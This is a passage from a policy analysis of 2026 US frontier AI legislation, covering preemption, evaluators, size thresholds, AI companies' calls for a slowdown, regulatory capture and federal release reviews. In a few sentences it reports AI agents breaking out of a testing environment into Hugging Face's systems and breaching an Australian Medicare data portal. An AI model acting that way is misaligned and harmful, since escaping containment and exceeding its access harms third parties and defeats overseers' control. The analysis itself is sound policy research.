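The bill had two weaknesses as safety oversight. It treated a model's safeguards as acceptable if they made its expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, so a developer could defend a dangerous model by pointing to large benefits. The verification organizations would also depend for income on the companies they assessed. To limit this dependence, the bill included conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports by Congress's auditors on the organizations' independence.

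The bill's preemption became narrower in July, but the change did not help state safety laws. Trahan's office said the bill now left states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. These exemptions led Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, to support the bill. An auditing expert quoted by Capitol Releases also welcomed the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

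But the bill still barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The official summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets. The groups worried about other harms had won protection for the state laws they cared about, but the frontier safety laws could still be preempted. ARI published its assessment of the bill as *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

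### September's failed negotiations

For a few weeks in September, a Senate deal looked possible. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws.

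On September 16, ARI and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes some of the obstacles. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption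 if the federal standard was weak.

Lawmakers were also divided among rival proposals. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models and pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another bipartisan bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have required a "kill switch" in powerful models.

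AI companies also tried to influence the bills. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter legislation.

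### What changed after the election

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act.

| | July version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Bars new state duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Preserves stronger state laws |
| Evaluation | Licensed independent organizations assess the largest developers | Keeps independent evaluators |
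| Orders to developers | Temporary emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Adds corrective orders and keeps a power to block dangerous models |
| Regulator | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Safety standards | Government sets minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats | Trahan, without Obernolte |

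The largest change concerns state laws. The July bill already included independent evaluation and a Commerce Department regulator, so the election cannot be the reason for them. The corrective orders appear to be new, but they extend a system that could already restrict a model in an emergency.

The new treatment of state laws closely matches what ARI and its allies had asked for since June. If credit depends on whether a rule contains the opponents' own demand, they deserve much of it. The election probably made the change easier for Trahan to accept because, with Democrats about to control Congress, she had less need to offer preemption in return for Republican votes. The change lost bipartisan support, which still matters because President Trump could veto a bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan was still talking with Obernolte in early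 December.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they published its draft text on December 2. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, and the other two are Democrats. Jacobs described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy also wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so support for state authority came from both parties.

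Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for certain unintended harms their models caused to other people.

The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable. The center could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI development. This is the closest any of these bills comes to the pause campaigns' demands. But apart from the emergency powers, most provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could release several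 generations of models in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act takes a third approach. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, much as a utility needs an operating license for a reactor. Like the other two bills, it would leave stronger state laws in place. None of the three had become law by early December, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. A proposed Senate committee on AI could give later bills a single place to start, but it would not itself impose duties on developers.

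The White House has meanwhile acted without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A later president could easily drop that demand.

### Did incidents move lawmakers?

The serious incidents that AI systems caused in 2026 may explain the new bills better than organized opposition does. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, though the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16, arguing that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

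| Period | Incidents and warnings | Opposition and opinion | Laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | | Local campaigns against data centers grow | California and New York enact frontier laws; Trump signs the order against state AI laws |
| June 2026 | Medicare breach, not yet public | 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft |
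| July 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | New York pauses permits for large data centers | FRONTIER Act introduced |
| September 2026 | Medicare breach disclosed; Anthropic researcher resigns over extinction risk | Advocacy groups write to the Senate | Senate talks begin well, then stall |
| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Voters approve limits on data centers; nonprofits sue five AI companies | Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act outline |

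Lawmakers point to the incidents. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited the July break-in when the bill was released and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. In their statements presenting the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs and Beyer both mentioned incidents but not data centers or the election. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens.

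The timing limits how much the incidents can explain. California and New York acted months before they occurred. The June draft already provided for safety frameworks and independent verification organizations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The final text of the July bill is dated July 22, the same week Houchin described the break-in, so its sponsors had almost certainly written the main provisions earlier.

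The incidents seem to have increased the number of bills and lawmakers' interest in emergency powers to stop a model. In September, after the break-in and before the election, senators were discussing such a power while still planning to override state laws. The main House and Senate bills stopped overriding stronger state laws only after the election. This suggests the incidents did more to win support for emergency powers, while advocates and the election did more to protect state authority. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies disclosed more incidents in October and some lawmakers may have been changing their minds anyway.

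Incidents and organized groups also reinforced each other. ARI's September letter used the summer's incidents as its main argument for binding standards, and most of the signers had been working on AI policy before the break-in. Like the West German antinuclear movement before Chernobyl, they were already organized, though their strength was in Washington rather than in street protests.

States can cite California's lawsuit as another argument against preemption. California sued about four months after the break-in, while Congress was still debating its first frontier safety law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might not have prevented such a suit, because it would have preserved laws that apply to businesses generally. But it would have limited California's ability to write new safety duties in response to what the state learned.

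### Size thresholds and small developers

Nearly all the main proposals put their heaviest duties on the largest companies, so they are less likely to entrench big companies than the approval rules for GM crops, under which small and large developers paid similar amounts for each new trait.

| Law or bill | Test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
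| June 2026 draft | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, July, "large" | Over 10²⁶ operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July, "very large" | Over 10²⁶ operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |

The computing-power threshold alone excludes most start-ups. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but a company that can pay it is still not small in the usual sense.

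The main duties in the June draft depended on a revenue test. The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could therefore have trained frontier models without being subject to those duties. The July bill mostly closed this gap by lowering the revenue requirement to $50 million and adding a spending test. It also counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a large corporation could not avoid the duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary. The essay estimates that the top tier would contain about five companies.

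Suppose a company has just crossed the July bill's "large" threshold, with about $17 million in annual revenue and $333 million in annual development spending. If audits and reports cost it $5 million a year, they would take about 30% of its revenue but add only 1.5% to its development spending. The rule would be a nuisance but probably wouldn't keep the company out of the market, because investors who are already paying for expensive computing can cover the added cost.

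The July bill's effect on small companies that modify other developers' models is less certain. The bill counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular purpose. On a broad reading, a start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large, freely available model could count as a "frontier developer". It would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would need annual audits only if it also met the financial tests.

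The thresholds could also leave out dangerous models as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from later expansion of the rules but reduces safety somewhat.

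Licensing under the MONITOR Act could do more to entrench established companies, because a new developer would have to pay for approval before earning anything from its model. The severity would depend on the price of an evaluation and how long approval takes. Limiting the license to the most capable models could spare small developers, but not a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

### Power prices, children and jobs

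Congress has agreed more readily on who should pay for data centers' electricity than on frontier safety. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on June 18, and it passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee 52 to 0. In September, House leaders scheduled a floor vote under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. They normally use this procedure for bills they expect to pass easily (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

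The bill is less demanding than this support suggests. It would require state regulators and some utilities to consider making data centers that need at least 100 megawatts pay for the power equipment built to serve them. The regulators and utilities would have to hold a proceeding and explain their decision, but they could reject the requirement. States that had already considered a similar rule would be exempt, probably including many of those with the most data centers. Legislators could therefore vote for the bill without imposing a cost on anyone.

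The same committee also received the FRONTIER Act, which makes this a useful test of whether work on power bills displaces work on safety bills. The power bill advanced while the safety bill was still pending. In September, John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, doubted that an AI bill would get a vote, citing limited time and other priorities. But nobody has shown that the power bill displaced the safety bill. Preemption, Trump's opposition and disagreement over the right rules were larger obstacles, and an extra week of hearings would not have removed them.

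Measures against sexual exploitation have gone further. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people responsible, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both measures address a harm with identifiable victims and mostly burden the people who make or share the images, whereas a frontier safety law would impose duties on some of the country's most valuable companies.

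Jobs have received less attention than their prominence in polls would suggest. The June draft combined safety rules with workforce provisions, but in July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill. That is the opposite of what would be expected if concern about jobs were displacing safety, and it left the workforce provisions with less momentum.

California's record also suggests that a legislature can pass both frontier safety and child protection laws. Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, in September 2025 and a law protecting children from harmful chatbots about two weeks later. The chatbot law had support from grieving parents and attention from the news, while SB 53 relied mainly on experts and advocacy groups.

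## AI companies' calls for a slowdown

In the second half of 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies asked governments to help slow the technology they were building. Critics on the left and right suspected the companies of using public fear to win rules that would protect them from competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the main proposal. Most of it would restrain the leading companies more than the companies behind them. The parts most likely to protect established companies are permission to coordinate with one another and new limits on copying their models. Congress had not adopted any of the plan by early December, so claims about its effect on competition are still predictions.

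### From the employees' letter to the November plan

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

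Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed the letter by the next day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wanted the means to slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

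On September 12, Amodei (2026) made a stronger demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, and for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

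Public alarm may have influenced the timing, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over extinction risk three days earlier. But Amodei gives two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misbehaving group of agents could do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also proposed rules for frontier developers in June. Organized opposition therefore did not create the company's interest in regulation, though it may have made politicians more willing to listen.

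On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law but called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

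### Who would pay for each measure

The second and third columns of this table are predictions based on how each measure would work. The last column lists what had happened by early December.

| Measure in the November plan | Who would pay most | Whom it would slow | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Companies that train new frontier models often | Hardly anyone | California requires safety frameworks and incident reports |
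| Outside testing | Every covered company, for each model | New companies more than leaders | Some companies agreed to federal tests |
| Resident evaluators | Companies that do not yet have them | Hardly anyone | Anthropic admitted them voluntarily |
| Power to block training or release | The first company to reach a dangerous ability | Leaders and the most capable open-weight developers | The government made Anthropic withdraw two models |
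| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies that rely most on AI for research | Leaders | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait |
| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | Depends on the design | Leaders or followers | Anthropic delayed one training run |

Under the first measure, developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. This takes staff time but costs little compared with training. Anthropic's June framework applied only above certain levels of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, so most small companies would be exempt. However, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether similar exemptions in other proposals, based on revenue thresholds of $500 million, spare them compliance costs.

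Government agencies or organizations they license would then test each frontier model for dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. As with the approval of GM crops, delays would hurt new companies most, because they have no older products to sell in the meantime.

Resident evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether a company's safety practices work as described. Anthropic has already agreed to this, and a law would require the same of rivals that have not. Amodei compares the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power to block a model.

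That power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. The leading companies would normally face it first because they develop new capabilities first. Other companies would face the same test later, and the result might depend on the quality of their safeguards. A large company with hundreds of safety researchers could then win approval for a model that a smaller company could not get approved.

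During the waiting period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help develop later ones. A company that produced three such models in a year would spend 180 to 270 days unable to use its newest model for research, compared with 60 to 90 days for a company that produced one. The wait would therefore slow the fastest-advancing company most. Foreign competitors outside American law would not have to wait.

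The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modeled how long the wait would delay automation (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, the median delay would be about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The results range very widely and depend on the group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

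The plan is least detailed on how to limit the whole industry's rate of progress, the part whose design matters most for competition. Suppose the leader uses 100 units of computing power for AI research and a follower uses 20. A cap of 50 units per company would halve the leader's computing power and leave the follower's unchanged. If each company instead had to halve its computing power, the leader would keep its five-to-one advantage.

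### Open-weight models and foreign rivals

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anybody can run or change it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then cannot withdraw the model after an incident or stop users from training away its safeguards. A regulator that judges models by their safeguards would therefore have trouble approving the most capable open-weight ones. The safety concern is real, but this would also benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

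The opposite could also happen if courts protect open-weight models from regulation, because the rules would then bind only closed models and make open ones more competitive. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei wants Congress to combine his five measures with stricter controls on chip sales to China, a block on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers, and a crackdown on distillation. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, which lets a company cheaply copy some of a leading model's abilities. There are national security arguments for these proposals, but they are also the part of his program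 that most clearly helps the leading American companies. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open-weight models, although the company said it had never advocated banning them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. According to AIAIAI.FYI, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want regulation to secure their market position and block new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative *National Review*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

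Critics on the left mostly want regulation but do not want these companies to design it, a position Noah (2026) takes in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company met similar suspicions in June when it warned that AI might soon improve itself, days after confidentially filing to go public.

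The critics are describing a version of "bootleggers and Baptists" in which the companies that would profit from regulation also make the moral case for it. But a company can want regulation for other reasons. Monsanto's executives asked for it in 1986 largely to reassure the public, and AI companies have a similar need.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in *The American Prospect*, suggests that financial strain could be the real reason AI companies are calling for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI spend enormous sums on development. Neither can easily cut back alone without falling behind, but both could save money if everyone slowed down together.

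The evidence that financial strain explains these calls is mixed. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments are a heavy burden, but training fewer models saves little if the company has to pay for the computers anyway, and it needs sales from better models to cover the cost. Anthropic also sold about $81 billion of shares on November 19, according to the Associated Press, so an immediate cash shortage is unlikely to explain the plan it published 11 days later. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety concerns. A company under financial strain would be unlikely to give up a chance to raise money, unless its chief executive expected the sale to go badly.

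Defenders of the plan can point out that it would bind the leaders first and that some companies have already slowed their own work. Besides OpenAI's pause in July, Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January and promised to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on more capable ones. These sacrifices are small. Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration.

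### What Anthropic asked for in private

Anthropic's lobbying gives its critics better evidence than its public essays do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft bill that *Politico* published in October would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government might not have been able to block a model likely to cause a catastrophe a year later.

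Anthropic's leaked draft AI bill would have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and would have preempted some state AI laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the draft put the company on the defensive. Anthropic soon promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

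Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that offers lawmakers such a text shows them what it would accept.

Six weeks later, Amodei took a stricter position. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

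Safety advocates probably deserve some credit for the change, since their criticism came between the two texts. But by then Democrats had also won Congress and the revised FRONTIER Act already preserved stronger state laws, so Anthropic had less to lose by giving up preemption in late November than it would have in October. New bill text from Anthropic would be better evidence of its intentions than an essay.

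### Permission to coordinate

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If frontier developers agreed to delay better models, a court might find the agreement illegal even if their motive was safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Saunders reported two days later that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted.

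Critics saw the companies' call for a slowdown as a request to form a cartel. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opposes suspending antitrust law for that purpose. Wimbish and Dayen cite a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to write their own standards, and call this "cartelization". Sacks replied to Amodei that the companies were themselves the leading developers and should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. His reply gave them little legal protection, because state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases.

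There is a precedent for the critics' view. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. Companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to spend less on it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they have.

The danger depends on what an exemption would allow. Sharing incident reports and test methods does little harm to competition. An agreement on how fast to improve products is riskier, because companies that face less competition can raise prices and cut research. If a public agency sets the speed limit instead, companies don't need an exemption, because each one only has to obey the law. The November plan is less open to this objection than the September call because it relies on legislation for its speed limits.

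### Federal release reviews

The federal government began to influence the release of frontier models in 2026 without any new law. It was responding to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, not to a protest or campaign. In May the Commerce Department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI to test powerful models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that companies cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

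President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order directs national security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough for the government to review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the review can last up to 30 days and that the order states it creates no licensing requirement.

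Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that this contradicted the voluntary approach in the order. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. On June 26 OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch 12 days later, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

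In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) also calls the result de facto licensing. He argues that developers comply with "voluntary" requests because they saw how the government treated Anthropic. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent, and the center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump. Still, "de facto licensing" fits what happened to both companies.

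This system lacks the features that let opponents influence nuclear licensing. The administration has not published its standards, so an advocacy group cannot easily show that officials broke them, and there is no hearing for intervenors to join. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

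So far the reviews have delayed leading companies rather than protected them. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese rivals and reports that OpenAI did not want the process to become the long-term default. A 30-day review might hurt a small company more, but there is no public record of this happening.

Closeness to government may affect competition among large companies more than competition between large and small ones. The Defense Department has tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, and OpenAI signed its own contract for such work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret standards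 would make it hard to detect. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes companies navigating "personalities and broader politics" without clear rules.

Few companies can count on this kind of influence lasting. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians in Washington had begun to see the industry's leaders as a serious political liability. If politicians lose votes by appearing close to AI executives, public hostility makes regulatory capture harder.

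### Evidence on influence and market shares

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of how companies influence regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which problems and solutions officials discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals over others. This suggests that critics who look only for rules that shut out competitors may miss the more common problem. But the study reports experts' perceptions and does not measure how often companies changed a law.

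Europe provides a clearer example. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose models from automatically counting as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The final law did not automatically put them in that category, but other companies and some governments had wanted the same result, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for it. Anthropic's October draft fits the same pattern of publicly supporting regulation while privately asking for a milder version.

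The best evidence that technology rules can change market shares comes from EU privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. A week later, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%, mostly benefiting Google and Facebook. Overall, these effects had disappeared by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers.

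That law applied to companies of nearly every size, while the main AI safety proposals put their heaviest duties on a few large ones, so the comparison is a warning about what could happen if lawmakers lowered or removed the thresholds. California's frontier safety law had been in force for only 11 months by early December, too short a time to show much about competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead the American market, but they were ahead before the law existed.
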